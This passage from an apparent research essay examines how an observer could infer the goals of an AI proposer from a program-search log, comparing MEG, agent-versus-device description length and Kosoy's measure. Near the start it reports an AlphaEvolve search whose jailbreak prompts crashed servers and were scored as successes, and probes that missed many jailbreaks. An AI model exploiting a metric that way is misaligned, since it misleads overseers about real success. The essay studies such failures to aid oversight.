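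A search can also overfit its evaluator without breaking any rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs in one run, starting from an attention probe. The weighted error on test data fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a smaller improvement than the validation data had suggested.

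Kramár and colleagues attribute a large early drop in validation error to noise, because training the same design from different random seeds gives different results. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their measured scores were normally distributed, the top scorer would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. The team reduced the noise by training each design from several seeds. In a log, comparing these scores with held-out performance would reveal this kind of overfitting, because the lucky scores wouldn't carry over.

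The evolved probes also did worse on some cases outside the search's objective. The search's score left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On a set of known jailbreaks, an ordinary attention probe missed 2.4% of attacks, an early evolved probe missed 42.3% and one from the end of the run missed 11.3%. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking metrics that the search isn't optimizing. An observer also needs such metrics to compare candidate goals.

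A team that used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts found an exploit. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the metric counted a missing response as a success. The team changed the metric to count missing responses as failures. Measuring the rate of missing responses would have revealed this exploit, whereas someone looking only at prompt length might have mistaken the long prompts for a preference for detail.

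Late in the run in the same work, the best programs gained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". One of the prompts had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of, so a high MEG for novelty in this log could simply reflect that instruction.

### Inferring a language model's reward function

Other researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models, in some cases to infer what people want. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns a reward from human demonstrations and uses it to improve a model, with further gains after ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using the method to probe learned reward models. Two papers from the same group address what the model itself has come to favor, which is the relevant question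 for a search log.

Both start from a base model and a version of it that the researchers trained to be less toxic, with a known toxicity classifier as the reward. They collect a continuation from each model for the same prompt and look for a reward function that ranks the trained model's text higher. Because they know the classifier, they can check the answer. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, model the probability that text a is preferred to text b as

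```
P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R(a) − R(b))))
```

where R is a weighted sum of the text's features and α is a fixed scale.

This formula applies exactly to the score-blind baseline. Suppose an observer pairs each logged proposal with a score-blind reply to the same prompt, and the proposer's policy is the baseline weighted by exp(β × u), as in the model behind G. Given a pair in random order, the formula gives the probability that a is the logged proposal, with β × u in place of α × R. For a pair in the constructed log with one change of algorithm and one tidying edit, the odds that the change of algorithm is the logged proposal are 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.3, a probability of 77%. The observer can therefore fit a utility function by training a classifier to tell logged proposals from score-blind ones, without computing Z or listing all possible programs.

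Many reward functions can fit the same pairs equally well, so Bou and colleagues estimate a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. They update it in rounds, and it narrows as evidence accumulates. When they used the distribution's average as the reward for training the base model again, toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. The remaining uncertainty also helped them flag unfamiliar prompts and misleading shortcuts, such as irrelevant keywords. For a search log, a wide distribution would be a sign that the data can't be used to distinguish a preference for speed from one for brevity, for example.

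*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs of texts that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. Its method adds a second component to the reward for these pairs and requires a larger margin between the two texts. The method recovered the known reward better than standard methods did, and retraining with the recovered reward reduced toxicity almost as much as retraining with the true one. The paper also proves that the stricter margins shrink the set of possible rewards. That result is weaker than it sounds unless the weights are limited in size, because multiplying a reward by a large number can satisfy a larger margin without changing any ranking. MEG would treat the original and multiplied rewards as the same goal.

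These checks are encouraging, but the setting was favorable. The researchers had trained the model on a single known reward, and each choice was one short continuation of a prompt. When we study the proposer in a search loop, we have no known reward to compare against, and its training may have given it several preferences.

Weighted sums of embedding features and neural networks are also hard to interpret. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward function as code, inside an evolutionary search that scores each candidate by how well it explains expert behavior. The resulting rewards were accurate on simulated robots, gridworlds and phone tasks, and agents trained on them performed well compared with imitation and with training on the true reward. One program-search loop could therefore look for the utility function of another. The function it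 found would still give only a lower bound on MEG, but an observer could read the code and see whether it rewards short programs, passing a particular test or a missing length check.

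## Weighing a goal against a mechanical description by length

In the constructed log, a table of the four logged frequencies, which contains no goal, predicts the edits slightly better than the evaluator's score does. But the table has three adjustable numbers, and the score has only one, β. An observer can compare them fairly by writing out each description in full and counting the bits. On this view, a system is goal-directed to the extent that saying "it pursues U", and then specifying whatever that leaves unpredicted, takes fewer bits than describing its behavior directly.

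### Short descriptions and real patterns

An efficient code uses log2(1/p) bits for an event of probability p, so a log takes fewer bits to record when its events are predicted well. The description length of a log is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the log using that model. A hundred moves by the mouse take 100 bits if the observer has no idea what it wants. If the mouse went toward the cheese 80 times, the hypothesis that it wants the cheese reduces this to 72 bits, plus a few more to state the goal and the 80%.

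Dennett defended a similar idea in a later essay, *Real Patterns* (1991). He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even when the description leaves errors to correct. Two observers may reasonably choose different descriptions of the same data, one short with many exceptions and the other longer with few. Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind.

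The 28 bits saved on the mouse are evidence that its moves have a pattern, but not that the pattern is a goal. "Step toward the side with the cheese, four times out of five" is a mechanical rule of about the same length. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two kinds of description in three examples, with different results. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a "want" to reach the ground, which would leave its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The goal description is far shorter for the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is only a few words.

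### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues express the comparison as a probability. They assume a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device description maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. An agent description consists of a utility function, an environment and a rule for choosing good actions.

An observer rarely knows which device or which goal to test, so the method averages over many of each. Every device gets a prior weight, and M_device is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices give to the observed outputs. M_agent is the same kind of average over goals. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

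```
P(agent | log) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)
```

An agent in this model usually chooses well. At each step it takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and any other action with probability ε. The error rate ε is unknown, but the observer doesn't have to estimate it, because the average over all values from 0 to 1 has a closed form:

```
P(log | u) = product over best choices of 1/b_k
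             × product over other choices of 1/(A − b_k)
             × 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, T_best) ]
```

Here A is the number of actions, b_k is the number of best actions at step k, T is the number of steps, T_best is the number of steps where the system took a best action, and C is the binomial coefficient. The last factor means that, before seeing any data, the observer considers every value of T_best from 0 to T equally likely and, for each value, every order of best and other choices equally likely.

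Suppose a system has four actions, one of which is best, and takes the best one on 8 of 10 steps. The formula gives its ten actions a probability of (1/3)² × 1/(11 × 45), or 1 in 4,455. Uniform choice gives them a probability of about 1 in a million, so the goal makes them 235 times as probable. If the observer was considering four equally likely goals, the average probability over them is still at least 59 times the uniform value.

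For their gridworld experiments, Orseau and colleagues built a simple class of devices. A device's only inputs are the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of four colored balloons) and its own last move. That makes 24 contexts, and about 10^14 rules that assign one of four moves to each. The devices can also make mistakes. Within each context, averaging over all possible probabilities reduces to keeping a running count. If the system has made a particular move 7 times in 10 visits, the forecast for that move is (7 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 57%.

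### Six walks on a grid

The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters moved a triangle around the grid and calculated, in nats, how surprising its path was under each description. Lower values are better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
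| Indirect route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The difference between the two columns is the logarithm of the odds. The straight path therefore favors "agent" by about 940 to 1. The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it favors "agent" by almost 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there at all. The wall-following path may look like a wish to avoid walls, but "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts it much better. (The paper gives the log-odds for this path as 17.24, which doesn't match the difference of 25.46 between its own two values. Either number makes an agent very improbable.)

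The random path shows a weakness of the method. It receives a 92% probability of being a device, although a uniform guess would describe it in only 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, fewer than either account needs. Orseau and colleagues assume that one of the two accounts must be true, so their probability measures only which account is better, not whether either is good. MEG has the opposite weakness, since MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with uniform choice but never with a mechanical rule. An observer should check a search log against both uniform choice and a mechanical rule.

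The path with changing goals needs a further idea. The triangle set off toward one balloon and turned toward the green one before arriving. Under a single fixed goal, the path costs 92.14 nats, much worse than the device account. Orseau and colleagues therefore use a switching prior, which assumes that after step t the system keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a goal afresh. The weight of each goal is updated by

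```
new weight = t/(t + 1) × (weight after the latest action) + 1/(t + 1) × (starting weight)
```

With this prior, the same path has a description length of 30.30 nats. For a system that never switches goals, the probabilities of keeping the goal multiply to 1/(t + 1), so the prior adds at most ln(t + 1) nats after t steps, which is only 5.3 nats after 200 steps. The prior doesn't combine well with the closed form for ε, so the experimenters used 50 fixed error rates instead.

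A proposer could realistically switch goals during a search. For example, it might raise the score for the first 100 proposals and then shorten the programs once gains become rare. With two candidate goals, specifying both and when the switch happens would take about 16 bits. If the second goal were as predictive as the score is in the constructed log, it would save that many bits in about 54 proposals.

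### Priors, interpreters and speed

The gridworld devices and goals had roughly comparable priors because their designers kept both classes small. For a general method, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device by 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest program. This is the prior of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. A 50-bit device then has a weight of 2^(−50), so describing behavior with the weighted average over all devices takes at most 50 bits more than describing it with that device alone. Goals can also have length-based weights.

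This prior is a problem because it limits how far an agent description can beat the best device description. The devices include an interpreter, a program that takes any goal and outputs the best actions for it. Attaching a goal to the interpreter turns an agent description into a device description that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, an agent description can never beat the best device description by more than 1,000 bits, however long the system is observed.

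A ceiling of 1,000 bits would not matter for 200 proposals of four types, because listing them takes only 400 bits. But the ceiling is much lower when every proposal is a separate choice, because the interpreter needs no planning, only the line "pick each edit with probability proportional to exp(β × gain)". The distinction between agent and device therefore depends on whether the observer allows a device to look up the gain of each option. If so, the score hypothesis is itself a device.

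Orseau and colleagues propose fixing this with the speed prior, which penalizes a program for its running time as well as its length, so a device that contains a planner is penalized for the time it spends planning. This can favor agent descriptions too much, because they carry no penalty for planning. If almost any device can be rewritten as an agent, almost everything will look like one. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, which gives each goal a weight of 2^(−2 × length).

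Scoring goals by length penalizes elaborate ones, but some goals that fit any behavior are short, such as a reward for whatever the system does.

### The constructed log

If the four edit types are equally likely, encoding the type of each edit takes two bits, so the constructed log takes 400 bits. Using the score with its fitted β reduces this by 60.5 bits, and using a table of frequencies reduces it by 62.9. The table has three free numbers because the four frequencies must sum to one.

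The description must include each fitted number. With n proposals, chance shifts an observed frequency by roughly 1/√n, so an observer can distinguish only about √n values, and specifying one of them takes half of log2(n) bits. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models, uses the same penalty. For 200 proposals, it is 3.8 bits per number. The score therefore needs 3.8 bits for its one number and the table needs 11.5 bits for its three, which makes the score's total description about 5.3 bits shorter.

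If the run continues to 2,000 proposals with the same frequencies, the bits needed to encode each number rise only to 5.5, but the table's better fit saves ten times as many bits as before. The table then gives the shorter total description, by about 12.8 bits. It becomes the shorter one near 815 proposals.

| Description | Fitted numbers | Bits for 200 proposals | Bits for 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
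| Uniform choice | 0 | 400.0 | 4,000.0 |
| Score | 1 | 343.3 | 3,400.2 |
| Score with diminishing returns | 2 | 344.7 | 3,381.9 |
| Frequency table | 3 | 348.6 | 3,387.4 |

The same thing will happen to any goal that is only approximately right. The score's forecast wastes 0.012 bits per proposal, so the total waste grows in proportion to the length of the log, while the bits needed to encode the table's two extra numbers grow only with the logarithm of that length. If the log is long enough, any fixed error in the goal, however small, will therefore make the goal-based description longer than the table. Almost every utility function an observer writes down will have such an error.

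If the frequency table wins on a long log, that is thus weak evidence that the proposer has no goal. The observer may only have got the goal slightly wrong, and the remedy is to refine it before giving up on it. The third line of the table refines the goal by making the second point of gain worth less than the first. This refined goal needs two fitted numbers, reproduces the logged shares exactly and beats the frequency table at any length. It overtakes the plain score at about 360 proposals. This works only because the log has equal numbers of tidying edits and renames. If their true shares were 11% and 9%, the refined goal would also lose to the frequency table, after about 4,200 proposals.

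The assumed pattern of mistakes matters even more here. In the model of Orseau and colleagues, an agent that fails to pick the best edit is equally likely to pick any of the others. With the score as the only goal, their formula gives 362.0 bits for the 200 proposals, against 346.7 for their device formula with a single context. The difference of 15.3 bits makes the probability of "agent" about 1 in 40,000. But when the exponential model describes the mistakes, the score gives the shorter description, because that model makes tuning constants more likely than tidying, and the proposer does tune more often than it tidies. An observer should therefore try more than one noise model before reporting "device".

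The counts also favor the score by leaving out how much each type of edit gains, on the assumption that anyone with the evaluator can measure it. If the observer had to include the gains in the description, the score would need three numbers in all, as many as the table, and would lose its advantage at every length.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that charges for the goal directly. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of one of her alignment proposals, gives it in this form:

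```
g(U)        = −log2 of the probability that a random policy does at least as well
              by U as the observed policy
weight of U is proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / (that probability)
```

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function U, the length of the shortest program that computes U. The logarithm of the weight is g(U) − K(U), so a goal is a good explanation if few policies would achieve it as well and it can be stated briefly.

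The constructed proposer gained 260 points in 200 proposals. If the random policies choose each edit type uniformly, the probability of gaining at least 260 points is about 4 in 10^20, so g is about 64.5 bits. This is close to the 60.5 bits from MEG because of a standard result on large deviations. For repeated single choices with an above-average gain, the share of random sequences whose average gain is at least ū falls as exp(−n × MEG), apart from a slowly changing factor. MEG and Kosoy's g are therefore nearly the same quantity for such choices, although MEG is computed from the quality of a forecast and g from the rarity of a result.

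A proposer that reliably lowers the score has a high MEG unless the observer adds the sign correction. But its g is close to zero, because almost any random policy would do at least as well.

Using uniform random policies can also make the comparison reward a goal that merely restates the behavior, a flaw readers pointed out in the comments on *PreDCA*. Only one sequence in 4^200 achieves the goal "make exactly these 200 edits in this order", so g is 400 bits. Stating that goal with the frequency table takes about 349 bits, which is 51 fewer than g. The goal "maximize what the evaluator returns" would beat it only if it took fewer than about 13 bits to state. At 2,000 proposals, the goal that lists the exact edits would win even if the score goal took no bits to state.

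The answer in those comments is to draw the random policies from a simplicity prior, which gives a policy describable in k bits a probability of about 2^(−k). The exact copy then gains nothing, because the observed policy can itself be drawn. If the observed policy takes 349 bits to describe, a random policy matches it with a probability of at least 2^(−349). So g is at most 349 bits, which is about the length of the goal's description. Kosoy and Appel likewise note in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that a policy's complexity limits its intelligence under a prior of this kind.

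With this change, Kosoy's measure, g, falls far below MEG. "Always change the algorithm" is a short policy that would earn 400 points in 200 proposals, well above the logged 260. If it takes ten bits to state, a policy drawn at random from the simplicity prior does at least as well as the proposer with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024, so g is at most 10 bits. MEG stays at 60.5 because it measures how well the goal predicts the edits, whereas g with a simplicity prior measures how hard it is to score as well as the proposer. A thermostat would also score low on g, since a one-line rule keeps the room at the right temperature.

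Four edit types are therefore too coarse for applying Kosoy's measure to a search log. The hard part is writing programs that score well, and no short policy is likely to do that on an open mathematical problem. An observer would have to use whole programs as the options and count how often simple generators match the proposer's results.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) develops the idea into the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. It uses the best pair of a utility function and a set of prior beliefs, and subtracts the complexity of both, so a system with odd beliefs can still count as an agent. She suggests reading the result as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Goals that reward the policy for whatever it does typically fail, because describing them takes as many bits as they explain. There is no canonical goal to assign to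 a rock, so she expects the inferred utility function to be well defined only for strongly agentic policies.

Much of this is still unproven. Kosoy lists several open problems, including how the possible values of the measure are distributed, and one of her conjectures about recovering a unique utility function was false as stated. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed exactly, so an observer has to use the shortest description found so far. The observer should count the evaluator as already known. Otherwise a 1,000-character evaluator could add thousands of bits to the description of the goal, and almost any rival would then explain a log of 200 edits more briefly than the score does.

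### Building a fair rival

The result of any such comparison depends on which devices the observer allows. In the gridworld, the device accounts used only the cell ahead and the last move, while the agent accounts used the triangle's position and a full map to plan. That extra information may explain some of the advantage of "agent" when the triangle is on its way to a balloon. For a proposer, both accounts should have access to the whole prompt, but the device should not calculate what each possible edit would gain, because then it would contain the goal.

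The frequency table is the simplest mechanical description, and adding context can improve it. A table that also depends on the previous edit type has 12 free numbers, so at 200 proposals it has to save 34.4 bits more than the plain table to make up for its extra length. A table with one set of frequencies for prompts in which the last edit raised the score, and another for all other prompts, has to save only 11.5 bits more. This second table is worth trying because repeating whatever worked last time is a plausible habit. That habit responds to scores but does not compare the consequences of the available edits.

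The score-blind proposer is another natural device. Its frequencies come from separate samples, so they don't have to be fitted to the log. On the constructed log it saves 34.1 bits. Letting the score shift those frequencies saves another 22.0 bits but adds 3.8 to the description, for a total of 347.7 bits. Using the score alone gives a shorter total, 343.3 bits, because the score-blind model tidies twice as often as it renames and the logged proposer does not. The 4.4-bit difference is too small to outweigh the direct evidence of the model's habits that an observer has from running it.

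Observers can also search for devices automatically. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict the next move of a person or a language model in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each language model made 90,000 choices, playing 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 scripted opponents. The human data came from 411 people. The search rewarded programs for predicting held-out games and for being easy to understand, which the researchers measured by counting the operators and operands in the code. The resulting programs predicted behavior better than the baseline models, which included a standard model from behavioral game theory and a neural network.

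The method would suit a proposer only with far more data. At eight bits per character, a 300-character program takes 2,400 bits, six times the length of the uncompressed constructed log. The 90,000 rock-paper-scissors choices take about 143,000 bits under uniform choice, so a program of that size can easily save more bits than it takes. An observer with several long runs could pool them. With less data, it is better to judge the programs as Wang and colleagues do, by their predictions on proposals that the search never used.

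The Bayesian information criterion penalizes complexity using only the numbers of fitted parameters and data points. These were the same for all of Wang and colleagues' programs, so they used a separate measure of simplicity. Two device programs for a proposer could likewise have identical settings but very different amounts of code, so the observer should also penalize code length.

Their best programs also show how the interpreter problem can arise in practice. The simplest good program for people and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learn a value for each move and model the opponent. The Gemini program has the more sophisticated opponent model and also updates its values for moves it did not make. A search for mechanical descriptions had therefore returned programs that weigh options by value. If a search for a mechanical description of a proposer finds a program that estimates the score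 of each edit and favors the higher ones, the observer should count that program as evidence for the goal. Wang and colleagues warn that their programs may not match the real causes of behavior, so even such a finding would be little evidence of what happens inside the model.

None of these comparisons examines the proposer's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) makes this restriction explicit by representing a system only by its outward behavior. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), counts a system as an agent if it behaves as if it were maximizing the probability of some goal event. *Goals and short descriptions* considers two game-playing programs, one that works out its moves from the rules and one that looks them up in a long list. If their moves are identical, every measure based on description length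 gives them the same result, and only a change to the rules would distinguish them.

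## Excluding trivial and gerrymandered goals

On the constructed log, the evaluator's score has a MEG of 0.210 nats per proposal. A utility function with no purpose behind it reaches 0.218 nats, the most that any utility function of the edit types can reach. It sets the utility of each edit type to the logarithm of how often the proposer chose it, which gives ln 60 = 4.09 for tuning constants, ln 100 = 4.61 for changing the algorithm, and ln 20 = 3.00 each for tidying and renaming. At β = 1, the model policy then picks each type in proportion to its count, so its forecast is identical to the logged shares.

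This "goal" only restates the frequency table, and the recipe works for every log. If a proposer renamed variables 200 times in a row, the recipe would return the maximum of 1.386 nats, even though renaming gains nothing.

A trivial goal is a utility function that fits any behavior because it rewards whatever the system did. A gerrymandered goal is one that an observer defined after the fact to fit the observed behavior. For example, "raise the score on these seven test cases" is gerrymandered if the observer picked the seven after seeing the results. A search for the best-fitting goal will tend to return trivial or gerrymandered goals instead of the real one.

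### Rewarding whatever the system did

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses the general form of this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts with the premise that inconsistent preferences are costly. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea ends up with tea again and three pennies less. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent that meets a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. From this, some people concluded that capable AI systems will be goal-directed.

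Shah's objection is that every system maximizes some utility function anyway:

```
U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h
          0 otherwise
```

Any behavior maximizes some utility function. Even the person swapping drinks maximizes one that rewards making exactly those swaps. Maximizing a utility function therefore can't by itself imply goal-directedness.

In a search log, the history could be just the turn number. The trivial goal is then to make exactly the logged edits in order. Its MEG on the constructed log is 1.386 nats per proposal, and it would be the same for a proposer that chose its edits by rolling a four-sided die. This happens because the log has only one reply per prompt, and even random behavior looks deterministic when the observer sees each situation only once. If the observer sampled many replies to each prompt, the die-rolling proposer's value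 would fall toward zero.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies to this kind of criticism that coherence is about utility over specified things. Its theorem counts only the final state. This restriction is essential because freely chosen rewards for earlier steps could be large enough to make any policy optimal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that what matters is whether coherence makes goal-directed behavior more probable, which it can do without logically implying it. Neither reply defends a utility function that may depend on anything.

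### Program text as the target

For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs. Text is the model's action, and every deterministic policy has maximum MEG with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough.

In program search, the program is the text the model writes. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and writes 500 of them per proposal, the ceiling on MEG is 500 × ln 50,000, or about 5,410 nats per proposal. A model that always gives the same reply to a prompt reaches this ceiling, whether the reply is a record-breaking circle packing or an unrelated poem. If the model samples its replies at random, the best-fitting utility function reproduces the model's own probabilities, and MEG equals the ceiling minus the entropy of the replies, so it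 measures how repetitive the model is.

The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals leads to the same conclusion. Because the evaluator is fixed, the proposer's decision affects the score, length and running time only through the program's text. MEG for the text is therefore at least as high as MEG for any of the three, so a high value for the text is no reason to think that the text itself is the proposer's goal.

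### Any goal, given the right planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to eliminate the bad candidates. The paper divides an account of behavior into a reward function R, which specifies the system's goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's skill, biases and mistakes. An account is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

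They first prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy π. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. For example, the claim that the constructed proposer wants to rename as many variables as possible fits the log perfectly if we also assume that the proposer is so bad at getting what it wants that it changes algorithms half the time. Observing the proposer in more environments doesn't help, because the planner can reproduce its behavior in all of them.

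A planner like that seems contrived, so the natural response is to prefer simpler accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and consider three degenerate accounts:

```
(p_π, 0)       no goal; the planner always outputs π
(p_g, R_π)     reward 1 for doing what π does;
               the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward
(−p_g, −R_π)   reward −1 for doing what π does;
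               the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward
```

Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces π, so no compatible account can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate account consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so it can't be much more complex than π. All three are therefore among the simplest compatible accounts.

A similar argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its negative. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, the policy stays the same and the change adds only a few lines of code. So "the proposer wants a high score and plans well" is about as simple as "the proposer wants a low score and does the opposite of what would achieve it."

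What counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible account is the single character "0", so the results apply only to languages that can express these basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible accounts of people are more complex than degenerate ones, because sensible accounts need so much detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behavior alone doesn't determine how much of this effect to call a mistake, and people's judgments about it vary between cultures and with the order of the questions.

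Other ways of penalizing complexity fail too. Adding a penalty for running time doesn't exclude the account with no goal, because its planner runs as fast as π. That account goes unpenalized if the penalty applies only to the reward function, and an account whose planner takes the best immediate action is barely penalized if it applies only to the planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex also fails, because someone can satisfy the rule by using one degenerate account in half of the situations and another in the rest.

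Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions that can't come from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

### What the measures assume instead

MEG models every system as a noisy maximizer with a single free number, β. With a constant utility function, the maximizer chooses uniformly, so the account with no goal has a MEG of zero. As β grows, the maximizer approaches the planner that always takes the best immediate action, so MEG allows the goal "do what was done" unless the observer keeps the action out of the target variables. β can also be negative, which allows the reversed goals. The sign correction excludes them by assuming that a system with a goal does better at it than chance.

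The agent–device comparison of Orseau and colleagues treats a planner that outputs π regardless of the goal as a device. Devices are the rival explanation in this comparison, so such a planner doesn't need to be excluded. The goal "do what was done" was impossible in their gridworld because the only goals were four balloons, but in the general method only the penalty on a goal's length discourages it. The method partly allows reversed goals, because the error rate can be anything from 0 to 1. With four actions, one of them best, an error rate of 3/4 is random choice and a higher rate means avoiding the best action. If a system never takes the best action, the agent model can therefore fit it better than random choice does, by up to ln(4/3) = 0.29 nats per step.

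Because of these assumptions, both methods can give misleading results for systems whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a second proposer is trying to raise the score but wrongly believes that tidying gains 2 points and changing the algorithm gains nothing. It tidies in 50% of its proposals, tunes in 30%, and changes algorithms and renames in 10% each. Its real average gain is 0.5 points, below the 0.75 points expected from choosing uniformly, so its corrected MEG is −0.049 nats. If MEG were calculated from the gains it believed in, the result would be 0.210 nats, the same as the first proposer's. The agent–device comparison, with the score as the only goal, would put the probability that it is an agent at about 1 in 100 billion.

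Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy maximization too strong an assumption for people, because people's errors are often systematic. It may also be too strong for a language model, which can be wrong about which edits help. The observer could check for such mistakes by asking the model to predict the gains of several edits before it sees any results.

Evidence about how a system makes its decisions can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The call fits both explanations, but we could tell which is right from the algorithm behind it, provided that the names in the algorithm mean what they seem to mean. Some proposers explain their edits in words, and those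 explanations also may not mean what they seem to mean.

### Remedies, and goals that survive them

MacDermott and colleagues deal with trivial goals mainly through the choice of outcomes. The observer can choose target variables, such as the squares an agent reaches in a gridworld, that exclude the system's actions. For the constructed log, the target would be the gain in score. Any utility function of the gain must assign the same value to tidying and renaming, because both have zero gain. If the proposer had tidied 15% of the time and renamed 5%, the restated frequency table would reach 0.244 nats, but no utility function of the gain could exceed 0.218 nats.

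In the constructed log, both shares are 10%, so the restriction removes nothing. The remaining goal is the one with diminishing returns. It looks like a sensible preference, but its values come directly from the frequencies.

The remedy weakens further as the outcome becomes more detailed. If the options are whole programs and the evaluator reports scores to ten decimal places, almost every program has a unique score. A utility function that rewards the logged scores then picks out the logged programs, even though it doesn't use their text. But recording only a few outcomes risks missing the real goal.

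MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. As an example of a gerrymandered goal, suppose the evaluator in the constructed log adds up the results of 20 test cases. Over all 20, tuning gains half as much as changing the algorithm, but the logged shares would fit better if it gained about two-thirds as much. The observer looks for cases in which it does, and finds seven on which changing the algorithm gains 1 point on average and tuning gains 0.7. "Raise the score on these seven test cases" then has a MEG of 0.218, compared with 0.210 for the full score.

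There are 77,520 ways to pick seven cases out of 20, so specifying the seven takes 16.2 bits. Their better fit saves only about 2.4 bits over 200 proposals, so the penalized comparison correctly favors the full score. But if the run continues with the same shares and gains, the comparison will favor the seven cases after about 1,400 proposals. If the seven are consecutive in the test file, there are only 14 possible starting points, and the comparison will favor them after about 320 proposals.

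Fixing the candidate goals before the run prevents the observer from fitting a goal to the results. With six candidates, picking the best one afterward requires only a small correction, at most ln 6 = 1.8 nats over the whole log. However, an observer who has already studied the model can gerrymander a goal in advance. If the observer writes down the logarithms of the score-blind shares as utilities before the run, this "goal" reaches 0.119 nats, more than half the value for the score. It describes only the model's habits, and its gain falls almost to zero when the log is compared with the score-blind baseline.

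Economists have a similar problem when they test whether a household's purchases could come from maximizing some stable utility function. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that when the data pass, it is hard to know whether the theory succeeded or the test was too easy. They use Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure of predictive success, which is the share of observations that a hypothesis gets right minus the share of all possible behavior that it allows. A related quantity, usually called Bronars' power, is the probability that random choices would fail the test.

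For single edits in the constructed log, the prediction "the proposer tunes constants or changes the algorithm" is right 80% of the time and allows two of the four edit types, so its success is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. "Anything but renaming" scores 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and "any edit" scores zero. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* raises a similar question about methods that can leave some options unranked and so don't always determine what a person would choose.

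The correction penalizes vague hypotheses, but a trivial goal can be very specific. "Make the same edit at each turn as in the log" always predicts correctly and allows only one of the four edit types at each turn, so its success is 0.75, the highest possible. The observer therefore has to apply the correction to the whole class of goals it came from. That class contains a goal for every possible sequence of edits, so it allows all behavior and its success is zero.

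For MEG, the observer can do something similar by generating random logs, repeating the entire search for a goal on each, and comparing the results. A second run provides another check. The table shows both checks for 200 proposals, assuming the second run has the same shares and gains as the first.

| Utility function | First run | Second run | Average on random logs |
|---|---|---|---|
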